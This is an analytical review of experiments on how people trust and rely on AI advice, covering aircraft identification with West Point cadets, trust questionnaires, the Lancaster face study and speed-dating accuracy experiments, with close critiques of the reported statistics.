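Horowitz and Kahn emphasize AI background most. This is an index from 0 to 1 that combines familiarity with AI, experience using it and factual knowledge about it. Knowledge counted for only a fifth of the index because 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

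Their hypothesis draws on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overrate what they know. It predicts that people who know nothing about AI will be wary of it, beginners will rely on it too much, and people with a substantial background will rely on it about as much as they should. Switching roughly followed this pattern. The table gives the switching rates that their models predict for AI advice.

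| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The fall in switching at the top of the index is less certain than it looks in the table. The 16% appears to be a prediction for a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics was 0.86, where the model's coefficients imply a switching rate of about 19%. The same coefficients put the peak at a score of 0.42, although three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. In the plain averages, switching peaks at a score of around 0.2.

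A more basic problem is that people at the two ends of the scale switched about equally often, around 20% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn call one end algorithm aversion and the other a balanced use of AI, but similar switching rates cannot be evidence of both.

An appendix has better evidence. It separates switches that corrected a wrong answer from switches that changed a right answer to a wrong one. Among participants who got fewer than three practice pictures right, corrections made up about 50% of these switches at the lowest levels of AI background and nearly 70% at the highest. Corrections would make up 50% for someone who guessed their first answers and followed the advice indiscriminately. So people with more AI background may have been better at choosing which advice to accept, though few participants were at the top of the scale.

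### The West Point cadets

In 2024 Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public as participants by arguing that they had no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. The West Point experiment tested that assumption.

Kahn and colleagues set out two opposing expectations. Officers under pressure to act quickly might leave too much of the decision to an AI. But cadets study AI and its responsible use, and know they may one day depend on such systems in combat, so they might be more careful than civilians.

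Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. Cadets who finished it earned a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, whether or not their answers were correct. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Young, university-educated public |
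|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| AI background index | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Baseline trust score (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switching rate, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switching rate, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |

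The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing. They switched about as often for AI advisers (6.5%) as for human advisers (6.1%). The 702 civilians switched at almost the same rate under both descriptions of testing, but this does not contradict the effect in the full survey. With a group of this size, and treating each round as independent, the true gap between the two rates could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.3 to +1.9 percentage points.

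These switching rates are not comparable with the 23% from the full survey. Elsewhere in their article, Kahn and colleagues give overall rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about double the rates in their comparison of descriptions, without explaining the difference. Counting the rounds without advice would lower the civilian rate only to about 20%, so the two sets of figures must also differ in some other way. In both sets, the cadets switched roughly half as often as the civilians. Relative changes are safer to compare. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by about 85% among cadets and by about 8% in the survey of 9,000.

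The experiment cannot show that the cadets' response was well calibrated, although Kahn and colleagues interpret it that way. Nobody asked the cadets what accuracy they expected, and the extensively tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets did use a cue that would be sensible in most real settings, where a system that has finished testing is usually a better choice than one that has not.

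The cadets in the experiment were responding to a sentence about how much testing and training the adviser had undergone. The adviser gave no confidence scores, although the Defense One news article *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) described the cadets as looking at the tool's own confidence indicators.

Cadets and the public had similar trust scores, but they also differed in ways that an overall score for baseline trust doesn't capture. Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits than the public and more worried about its dangers. When asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points, whereas among the public agreement led by 26.6 points. This difference could matter because someone who doubts that AI is more accurate than people has more reason to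 ask whether a particular system has been tested.

### Counting wrong advice and rejected advice

Kahn and colleagues measured errors in how participants responded to AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which they could check the aircraft against a guide. Following wrong advice counted as automation bias, and rejecting right advice counted as algorithm aversion. Cadets showed automation bias in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. The rates of algorithm aversion were almost identical, at 44.4% and 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

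Kahn and colleagues write that their figures for algorithm aversion cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they probably counted all the easier rounds with AI advice. Each person had five easier rounds, and four rounds in nine came with AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds for the cadets and 1,560 for the public. The totals in the article are 516 and 1,592. If they had included only contradictions, the totals would have been about half as large.

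If the totals include rounds where the AI agreed with the person's first answer, "rejecting right advice" includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer. Most of the cases must be like this. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds would have come with right advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. If all of these were genuine, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in nearly nine of every ten rounds with right advice, yet they identified 77% of the practice pictures correctly. The article's supplement does not show how often the adviser agreed, so the number of genuine rejections is unknown.

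This way of counting makes any group that seldom switches appear to show algorithm aversion in just under half of all rounds, because half of the advice is right. The similar figures for cadets and civilians are therefore not evidence that the two groups were equally averse to AI, and they cannot support the article's claim that people in both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

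The difference in automation bias is better supported. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier AI rounds, including those with correct advice. In a regression on the 870 rounds with wrong AI advice, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

Even these figures understate how often wrong advice misled people who could have been misled, because they include rounds in which a person's first answer was already wrong and the advice matched it. If people were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer in about 10% of the rounds in which wrong advice contradicted it, and the public did so in about 35%.

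The experiment covers only mistakes people make by following advice, not failures to act because an automated system gave no alert, which researchers also count as automation bias.

### Training or skill

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including education about AI, made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets' skill at the task could also explain the difference. By the benchmark, people who are right 77% of the time have more reason to reject advice of uncertain quality than people who are right 52% of the time. The civilians followed more wrong advice, but this was not necessarily a bias, given what they knew about themselves and the adviser.

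The difference between cadets and civilians remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but those scores are so noisy that the adjustment removes only part of any difference in skill. Among the 702 civilians, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.22 in the share of practice pictures they got right, and the actual standard deviation was 0.25.

The civilians may also have paid less attention. Their 52% came from practice rounds with no time limit and with the aircraft's features clearly visible. Someone who clicked at random would give up a right answer in a quarter of the rounds with wrong advice, which would count as automation bias. If one civilian in five clicked at random, that would account for about 5 of the 18 percentage points. It would also weaken the group's response to the description. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but cadets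 completing a survey for a course may well have been more careful.

The groups differ in several other ways, including sex and nationality. Sex probably explains little of the 9-point gap in overall switching. In the 2022 survey, women switched on AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often than men, so the different proportions of women in the two groups would account for only about 1 point of the gap. Nationality is harder to rule out, because the cadets were training to be American officers while the civilians came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country.

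The three years between the surveys also matter, because OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of AI, that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, and that the cadets' training is the most important difference between the groups. The last reason is circular, because the comparison is supposed to show this.

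Knowledge of AI does not explain the result in any simple way. Cadets scored almost twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge, and Kahn and colleagues place them further along the 2024 curve, towards balanced use. But the 2024 model's coefficients put the peak in switching at an index score of 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41. The two articles weight the index differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but on this reading the curve predicts that cadets should switch more than most people. In the 2026 regression, AI background was not detectably related to following wrong advice.

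A direct test would randomly assign cadets to receive the training either before or after the aircraft task. Horowitz was more cautious than Defense One's headline. He told the publication that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole.

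## Baseline trust in AI and how well it predicts reliance

The cadets and the young civilians had almost the same baseline trust, yet the civilians changed their answers about twice as often. Other studies also suggest that people's general opinion of AI is a poor predictor of how often they will follow a particular system. Their trust in that system predicts this better, but still not well.

### Where baseline trust comes from

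*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) summarises a common model of trust in automation, by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, which has three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in any context, and varies with culture and age. Situational trust depends on the task, its risks, and the person's mood and self-confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from experience with one system.

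Baseline trust depends mostly on a person's general tendency to trust, but also on what they have heard and experienced. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley note in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025) that colleagues' reports and bad experiences with other machines can lower trust in a system before a person has used it.

In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), trust in AI also correlated with literacy in generative AI (r = .59), self-esteem (r = .28) and loneliness (r = −.31). These correlations don't show what causes what. For example, people who know more about AI may come to trust it, or people who trust it may use it more and so learn more.

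Many people have to decide whether to trust AI with very little experience of it. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries short pitches for pairs of fictional AI products, such as a restaurant recommender and an investment adviser. Participants chose which product in each pair they would be more likely to trust, and could explain why. One respondent disliked a product's data collection but expected the data to make it more accurate. A single trust score would not show both of these opinions.

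### What the questionnaires ask

The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale is a typical measure of baseline trust. People rate their agreement with 20 statements from 1 to 5. The positive ones include "Artificially intelligent systems can help people feel happier", and the negative ones include "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Researchers reverse the scores for negative statements, so a high score always means a favourable attitude. Someone could respond to these two statements without knowing whether a particular AI system is good at labelling aircraft.

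Other questionnaires ask about one system, usually after people have used it. The most cited, according to Patton, is a 12-item checklist from 2000 that covers both trust and distrust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a recent validation of this checklist for modern AI, along with a three-item short form. Scores on both versions changed when researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on it.

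Some questionnaires mix baseline trust with trust in a specific product. The one in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) includes "I usually tend to trust automated systems", which is about automation in general, and "The system demonstrates competence in the tasks it was designed for", which is about a single product. An average of these answers would not measure either kind of trust.

Researchers do not agree on what the scores mean, either. Patton cites a review that found over 30 measures of trust, and *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) concluded that two trust scales measured different things. *Show me the evidence* (2026) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* report identical statistics for what appears to be one experiment, but the first calls people's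 ratings "subjective trust" and the second "subjective reliance".

A trust questionnaire also doesn't measure how good people are at the task themselves. Two people could give identical answers about a system when only the less skilled one should follow it, so trust would predict reliance imperfectly even if everyone answered honestly and acted sensibly. Patton's own experiments fit this explanation. People managing a simulated warehouse or looking for hostile ships used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence.

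### How strongly trust and reliance correlate

Patton reviewed studies that measured both people's reported trust in automation and their use of it or agreement with it. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a later review, also describes the correlation as quite low.

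This relationship is weak. If trust and reliance both followed a bell curve, about 55 of every 100 people with above-average trust would also rely on the system more than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

The 25 correlations in Patton's table range from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight are negative. Small samples explain some of this spread, since the highest correlation comes from a sample of six people. But the estimates based on more than 50 people still range from −0.22 to 0.45, so there may be no single correlation that applies to every task. Giving larger samples more weight would raise the average only slightly, to about 0.165.

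Imprecise measurement also makes correlations look weaker than they are. If 70% of the variation in each measure were real and the rest noise, a true correlation of 0.21 would appear as 0.15. Even with a correlation of 0.21, trust would be a poor stand-in for reliance.

Some recent studies of AI advice report stronger links. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment with dermatologists, trust in the system explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. Dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to adopt its correct advice when they had started out wrong, but also less likely to keep a correct answer when the system contradicted it. The article reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in the first tendency and 21% in the second, but its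 test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%. The larger figures appear to be the correlations, 0.24 and 0.21, written as percentages.

Grawitch's *The Judgment Problem Behind AI* describes a similar pattern in a survival exercise set on the Moon, where participants had no good way to check the advice. Those who saw the AI as more trustworthy used its recommendations more, regardless of quality, so whether their trust helped or hurt them depended on how good the advice was.

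*Show me the evidence* and its companion report the highest recent correlation between trust and agreement with the AI, 0.425. This figure is hard to interpret because the correlations within the three groups that saw different explanations were all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The overall correlation could still be positive if the groups differed greatly in both trust and agreement; otherwise, some of the signs must be wrong.

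### General trust is a weaker guide

Most of these figures concern trust in a particular system. Baseline trust is less directly related to behaviour, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI.

Ranes and colleagues measured both kinds of trust in 17 US Army aviators. The aviators completed a six-item questionnaire on their general trust in automation, then four five-minute sessions on a simulator where they did four jobs at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any job to an automated system that was 70% or 90% reliable, depending on the session. After each session they filled in the 12-item checklist about the system.

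Aviators with more general trust also trusted the system more, but neither score predicted how long they left the automation on. Task type and workload mattered more. The aviators handed tracking and resource management over to the automation more often than other tasks, and they were more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when their workload was high.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of trust. With 17 people, a correlation has to be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

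A rough calculation suggests that baseline trust might have only a small effect on reliance. The aviators' general trust and their trust in the system correlated at about 0.5. If general trust affects reliance only through trust in the system, and trust in the system correlates with reliance at Patton's average of 0.15, then general trust would correlate with reliance at about 0.07. A researcher would need around 1,500 participants to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small. Horowitz and Kahn's survey was large enough, but most laboratory studies are not.

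### When trust falls and reliance does not

Comparing people with each other does not show how their reliance changes when their own trust changes. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* and concluded that falls in reported trust do not consistently produce matching falls in reliance.

This conclusion rests on very little behavioural evidence. Only one of the six studies deliberately introduced AI errors, after which participants' reported trust fell more than their reliance did. In another, describing a decision as high-risk affected people's stated trust in the AI more than their use of its advice. The other four did not directly measure changes in reliance.

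Patton and Wickens found a similar difference across experiments that varied the automation's reliability. As reliability improved, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as reliance. But *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* reports that people's reliance followed the automation's accuracy while their reported trust did not change. These participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which the article suggests may have changed how they viewed it.

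A user can reasonably trust a system less and still rely on it as much as before. If a system's accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, a user who is right 70% of the time should trust it less. But unless she can tell which cases it gets wrong, she should still follow it whenever they disagree, because it is still right more often than she is. That changes only if its accuracy falls below hers.

### The Lancaster experiment

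A 2026 experiment from Lancaster University tested whether people who like AI judge its advice less well. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues showed 295 online participants 80 faces, 40 real and 40 computer-generated, and asked them to judge which were which. The researchers made up a prediction to go with each face, and exactly half the predictions were right. They told participants that the predictions came from either an AI system or other people, depending on the participant's group.

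Participants were about as accurate with AI guidance (66%) as with human guidance (67%). People in an earlier study were also 67% accurate with no guidance. Participants agreed with the AI on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. For human guidance, the figures were 30.2 and 16.7.

Pearson and colleagues also asked how much participants had used the guidance.

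| Participant's own account | Agreed with right guidance (of 40) | Agreed with wrong guidance (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always used it | 29.6 | 20.1 | 62% |
| Sometimes used it | 30.8 | 17.1 | 67% |
| Did not use it | 29.6 | 14.0 | 70% |

A participant who ignored the guidance would agree with it on about 40 of the 80 faces, and one who always followed it would agree on all 80. Participants who said they always used it agreed on about 50. Pearson and colleagues suggest that some participants misremembered. Others may have meant that they always considered the guidance, since the answer they chose was only that they used it "to help them decide". Either way, their self-reported reliance was a poor guide to their behaviour.

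After the face task, participants completed the 20-item attitude scale. In the AI group, those who disagreed more with the scale's negative statements performed worse. Each extra point of disagreement, out of five, was associated with a drop of 0.19 (standard error 0.07) in *d′*, a measure of how well people tell two things apart. The group's average *d′* was 0.87, and by a rough calculation the drop amounts to about three more mistakes in 80 faces. There was no detectable relation in the group that received human guidance. Answers to the positive statements did not predict performance.

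Pearson and colleagues describe *d′* as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones. However, they count a "hit" as a correct answer when the guidance was right, and a "false alarm" as a wrong answer when the guidance was wrong. Counted this way, *d′* measures how well participants distinguished right guidance from wrong, and the averages in the article fit this interpretation. On this reading, the result is more relevant to trust because it concerns appropriate reliance. People with less negative views of AI were worse at choosing which of its advice to follow.

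Pearson and colleagues report a bias towards calling faces "real", but given these same counts, their formula would instead measure a general tendency to agree with the guidance. Attitudes to AI did not predict this tendency in the sample as a whole, so the experiment gives no clear sign that people who liked AI relied on it more overall.

Other reasons for caution are that only one half of the attitude scale had an effect, and that participants completed the scale after the task, so their experience may have influenced their attitudes. Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people, because attitudes predicted performance only in the AI group. But finding an effect in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. That requires a direct comparison, which the researchers do not report.

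The guidance was also no more accurate than chance, so relying on it indiscriminately could only worsen a competent participant's performance. With a good system, favourable beliefs might have helped. Pearson and colleagues cite a face-matching study in which people performed much better with automated support, especially if they thought well of the system.

### A gate or a weak proxy

Horowitz and Kahn think evidence about a particular system influences people only once they have enough trust in AI. Lee and See give trust a broader role, writing that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not.

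Other researchers regard trust as a weak proxy for reliance. Ranes and colleagues describe a gap between belief and behaviour, and conclude that questionnaires alone are not enough to predict whether aviators will use automation. Raees and Papangelis argue that reliance should be treated separately from trust, as a behaviour. If so, researchers should measure it by recording what people do instead of asking how much they trust the system.

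The low average correlation is compatible with a threshold effect, in which people with too little trust rely on AI less, but more trust above the threshold makes little difference. Suppose 15% of people fall below the threshold and rely on AI half a standard deviation less than everyone else. If trust made no difference among the other 85%, the correlation between being above the threshold and relying on AI would be only about 0.18. The switching rates in Horowitz and Kahn's survey roughly fit this pattern.

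Some evidence suggests that distrust does not always stop people from relying on AI. In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted AI's competence, complaining of invented facts, shallow reasoning and poor mathematics. They said they trusted human experts more but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to approaching an expert. These findings rest on students' own accounts of their behaviour, but they show how someone could rely on advice they distrust if the alternative is harder to reach.

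To test directly whether low trust in AI limits the effect of evidence about a system, researchers would need to measure trust before the task, randomly vary the evidence, and check whether sceptics respond to it less than others do. Horowitz and Kahn's survey did not meet all of these conditions, so the idea remains plausible but not established.

Trust scores are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. A correlation of 0.15 between the two is far too low, and even 0.4 would leave most of the variation in behaviour unexplained. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between reported trust and behaviour, but also others in which the two differed considerably.

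Researchers still have reason to ask about trust, because records of what people do don't explain why they do it. For example, the aviators used the automation about equally often at 70% and 90% reliability. They may not have noticed the difference, or they may have thought both versions were good enough. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and researchers would need to know what the aviators believed to choose between them. In the Lancaster experiment, attitudes were related to how well people chose between right and wrong guidance, even though they were not detectably related to how often people agreed with it.

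Trust may matter more when people decide whether to use AI at all than after they see its advice. Most advice experiments show everyone a recommendation, including people who would never have opened the program themselves. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, combined 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted people's intention to use AI. But intentions are self-reported, and the aviators' general trust did not predict how often they chose to turn the automation on.

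Stated preferences have the same limitation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither changed their behaviour when they had an incentive to choose well. People who say they want AI systems tested may be equally sincere, but saying so does not commit them to reading the results.

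## Stated accuracy, observed accuracy and what errors do to both

People who read a test result can judge a system's accuracy by the stated figure, by the successes and failures they see themselves, or by both. The stated figure is usually based on many more cases, but those cases may differ from the user's own. Users see how the system performs on their own work, but only over a small number of cases, and they can judge its accuracy this way only if they find out which answers were right.

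### Told one figure, shown another

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran the experiments that set the pattern for later work, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read about one dater, including how that dater had rated the other person, and predicted whether the dater would want a second meeting. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their answer.

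In the first experiment, 1,994 participants either learned that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large data set, or learned nothing about its accuracy. Those given a figure saw it again beside every prediction. Halfway through, everyone saw how many of the first 20 dates they and the model had got right. The model's score was always 80%, because all the groups saw the same predictions. The stated figures were also true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that made identical predictions for the 40 dates.

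Before the feedback, stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often participants switched to the model's prediction after first disagreeing with it. Participants switched more when stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was 60%, 70% or not given. After the feedback, stated accuracy accounted for 1.4% of the variation in switching, and its share of the variation in reported trust fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. Paying participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

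The stated figure lost less influence than these percentages suggest. Shares of variation shrink with the square of the gaps between groups, so the gaps themselves narrowed by only about half. Everyone also received the feedback, so there is no comparison group for judging how much the gaps would have narrowed without it.

Even a halving may be more than the evidence justified. The researchers had tested each model on 500 other daters. Adding 16 successes in 20 to 450 in 500 moves the expected accuracy from 90% to 89.6%, and adding them to 300 in 500 moves it from 60% to 60.8%. Participants who fully accepted the test results should hardly have changed their view of the model. But participants did not know how large the data set was, and they may have had limited confidence in testing.

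Two further experiments varied the record that participants saw.

| Experiment | Participants | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy, first half | Effect of the stated figure after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Smaller, but still present |
| 2 | 757 in total | 60% or 90% | 55% | Not detectable |
| 2 | (same total) | 60% or 90% | 100% | Present |
| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Present at all three levels |

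In the second experiment, the stated accuracy had no detectable effect after a record of 55%. Participants had good reason to disregard it, since a model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer of 20 dates right less than once in 10,000 tries. But the stated accuracy still had an effect after a perfect record, even though that record contradicts a stated accuracy of 60% just as badly. A model that is right 60% of the time would get all 20 dates right about once in 27,000 tries.

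People may therefore discount a high stated accuracy more readily than a low one. The evidence is weak, because the two halves of the second experiment used different dates. In the third experiment, which compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the stated accuracy still had an effect after people had seen an observed accuracy of 55%.

The third experiment also tested the effect of observed accuracy. Participants saw the model get different scores in the first half, including a perfect score for some, and then all saw identical predictions in the second half, 80% of them right. A better score in the first half made participants switch to the model's prediction more often in the second, whatever its stated accuracy.

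In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found that participants seemed to compare the model's score with their own and to trust the model more if it had done better. This resembles the rule of following advice when the system is more accurate than oneself. But a model that had fallen far short of its stated accuracy could apparently lose participants' trust even if it had outscored them, which suggests that stating a high accuracy can reduce trust when the system does not reach it.

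### Adding a confidence score

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added a confidence score to every prediction in the same speed-dating task. The scores were between 0.5 and 0.8 for some of the 1,224 participants and between 0.8 and 1 for others. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and its observed accuracy on the first 20 dates was 55% or 95%. After each final answer, participants estimated the chance that the model's prediction was right, so the experiment measured perceived accuracy separately from reliance.

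Confidence scores had a larger effect on perceived accuracy than stated accuracy did, but little effect on reliance. Among participants whose model scored 55%, higher confidence scores raised perceived accuracy by 7.2 percentage points (0.72 standard deviations) before the feedback. A stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised it by 2.7 points (0.26 standard deviations). The higher stated accuracy raised switching by 5.5 points, whereas confidence scores had no reliable effect on it.

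The two effects on switching were close in size, at 0.17 and 0.15 standard deviations, although only the first was distinguishable from zero. Part of the effect on perceived accuracy may also come from participants repeating the confidence score they had just seen, because they gave their estimate on the same scale from 0 to 1.

After the feedback, the model's observed accuracy generally had the largest effect on switching and reported trust. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that this may be irrational, since the observed accuracy was based on only 20 dates. But the two scores, 11 and 19 out of 20, were far enough apart to give participants reason to treat the models differently, though not to take either score as exact. A score of 11 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 32% to 77%, and a score of 19 with about 75% to nearly 100%.

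### Keeping one's own count

In the speed-dating experiments, participants were told how accurate the model was but never found out which of its predictions were right. They were comparing two reported figures, one from a test and one from their own session. Many users, by contrast, have to form their own impression of a system's accuracy, and that impression can change even when the accuracy does not.

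*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants reviewed the output of a system that was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds. After each round, they estimated its accuracy without counting. In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether the system had found the human faces in photographs, and their estimates fell between the first round and the third. In the other two, 144 online workers and 94 students checked whether it had correctly labelled passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook, and their estimates rose.

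The round accounted for about 2% of the variation in estimates for photographs, and for 17% and 5% in the two text experiments. The second text experiment varied the order of the passages, so the rise was not due to one particular order. The researchers excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75% of the errors, so participants had not simply missed them.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to how subjective the tasks were. A missed face is clearly an error, and participants may remember such errors as they accumulate. In the text task, participants also judged the five words that the system listed as its reasons. People can reasonably disagree about these words, and participants may have come to accept the system's choices.

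That explanation remains a hypothesis. The text task's label, history or computer science, was as objective as the presence of a face. The two tasks also differed in length and material, and participants saw the system's reasons only in the text task. Any of these differences could have affected whether the system seemed to improve.

The experiments mainly tested whether correcting a system changes people's opinion of it. According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy in the objective task, but the new results do not establish either effect. Trust and estimated accuracy did not differ significantly between participants who redrew the boxes around faces and those who only marked each output right or wrong. Those who redrew the boxes did have a more negative view of how the system had changed, and an earlier experiment by the same team had found lower trust.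 Telling participants that the system was learning from the corrections, which it was not, made no detectable difference.

### Outputs that clash with expectations

People can also judge an individual output by comparing it with what they expected. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each CV and saw an algorithm's rating as a percentage. Three of the algorithm's ratings matched a standard based on the judgement of six psychology graduate students, and the other three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart explaining each rating.

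| Measure | Accurate ratings | Inaccurate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Output was not what the participant expected (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Perceived accuracy of the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 2.51 |
| Distance between the participant's rating and the algorithm's | 14.7 points | 26.9 points |

The article reports that the effect on distance explains 3% of the variation, but its test statistic implies about 53%. In a statistical model, violated expectations accounted for the whole effect of inaccuracy on trust and for 5.3 of the 12.3 points by which the distance grew. The other 7 points may come from anchoring, in which people stay too close to a number they have just seen.

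The errors could have increased the distance between participants' final ratings and the algorithm's even if participants didn't notice them. Suppose someone privately rates an applicant at 60% and always settles halfway between her own rating and the algorithm's. If the algorithm's rating is 60%, the distance is zero, and if it is 30%, the distance is 15 points, although she gave the algorithm the same weight both times. The answers about expectations are better evidence that people noticed something wrong. But the researchers did not randomly vary expectations, so participants who already distrusted the algorithm might have found its ratings more surprising.

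The three inaccurate ratings came in one block and were all far too low, yet participants' opinion of the algorithm's accuracy fell by only 0.21 points on a five-point scale. They seem to have adjusted individual ratings more than their view of the system, which is poor resolution in Lee and See's sense.

People who saw the bar charts stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than people who did not. Hunsicker and colleagues had hoped the charts would help participants spot errors, by letting them compare a chart with the CV and see, for example, that the algorithm had marked down excellent English.

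### When an error comes and how serious it is

Two systems with the same accuracy can leave different impressions, depending on which cases they get wrong and when. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI system's labels for 14 images. Participants imagined that they were either looking for military threats or protecting children from harmful content on social media. The system made either no errors or one, which came at the start, at the end or at a random point. Each error was a false alarm about something harmless. A separate group of 117 people had helped to sort the images into more and less severe mistakes.

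Afterwards, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5, averaging 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. The article reports that severity explained 4% of the variation in ratings, but its test statistic implies about 1%. Timing explained more, about 6%, but that figure includes the difference between seeing an error and seeing none.

Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image, averaging 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a mild error in the same place. One participant wrote that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error, severity and timing each still affected trust, but the evidence that they reinforce each other was weaker (p = 0.08).

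Rating a system lower after a severe error may be reasonable, because the error shows that the system can make costly mistakes. That matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on it, even if it gets 13 of 14 images right regardless of how severe the error is. A lower rating based on the error's timing is harder to justify, because an error on the last image is no more informative about the system than the same error on the first.

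Participants rated the system right after the last image, when the late error was still fresh in their minds but the early one had been followed by 13 correct labels. The effect of timing might fade within a day, or disappear if people kept using the system. Some robot experiments have also found late failures more damaging, but Freel and colleagues cite another in which severe early errors did more harm. An early error could matter more when it makes people pay less attention to later successes, or stop using the system before they see any.

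The significant differences between groups were all in the military setting, and Freel and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving when the stakes are high. That conclusion is uncertain because each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. In the social media setting, trust was also 0.55 points lower after a severe final error than with no error, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. The experiment measured only trust, so the effect on reliance could well be smaller.

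### Judging advice that one cannot check

All of this assumes that users can recognise an error, but often they need advice because they cannot. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) studied what people do when they can check only some of an AI's answers.

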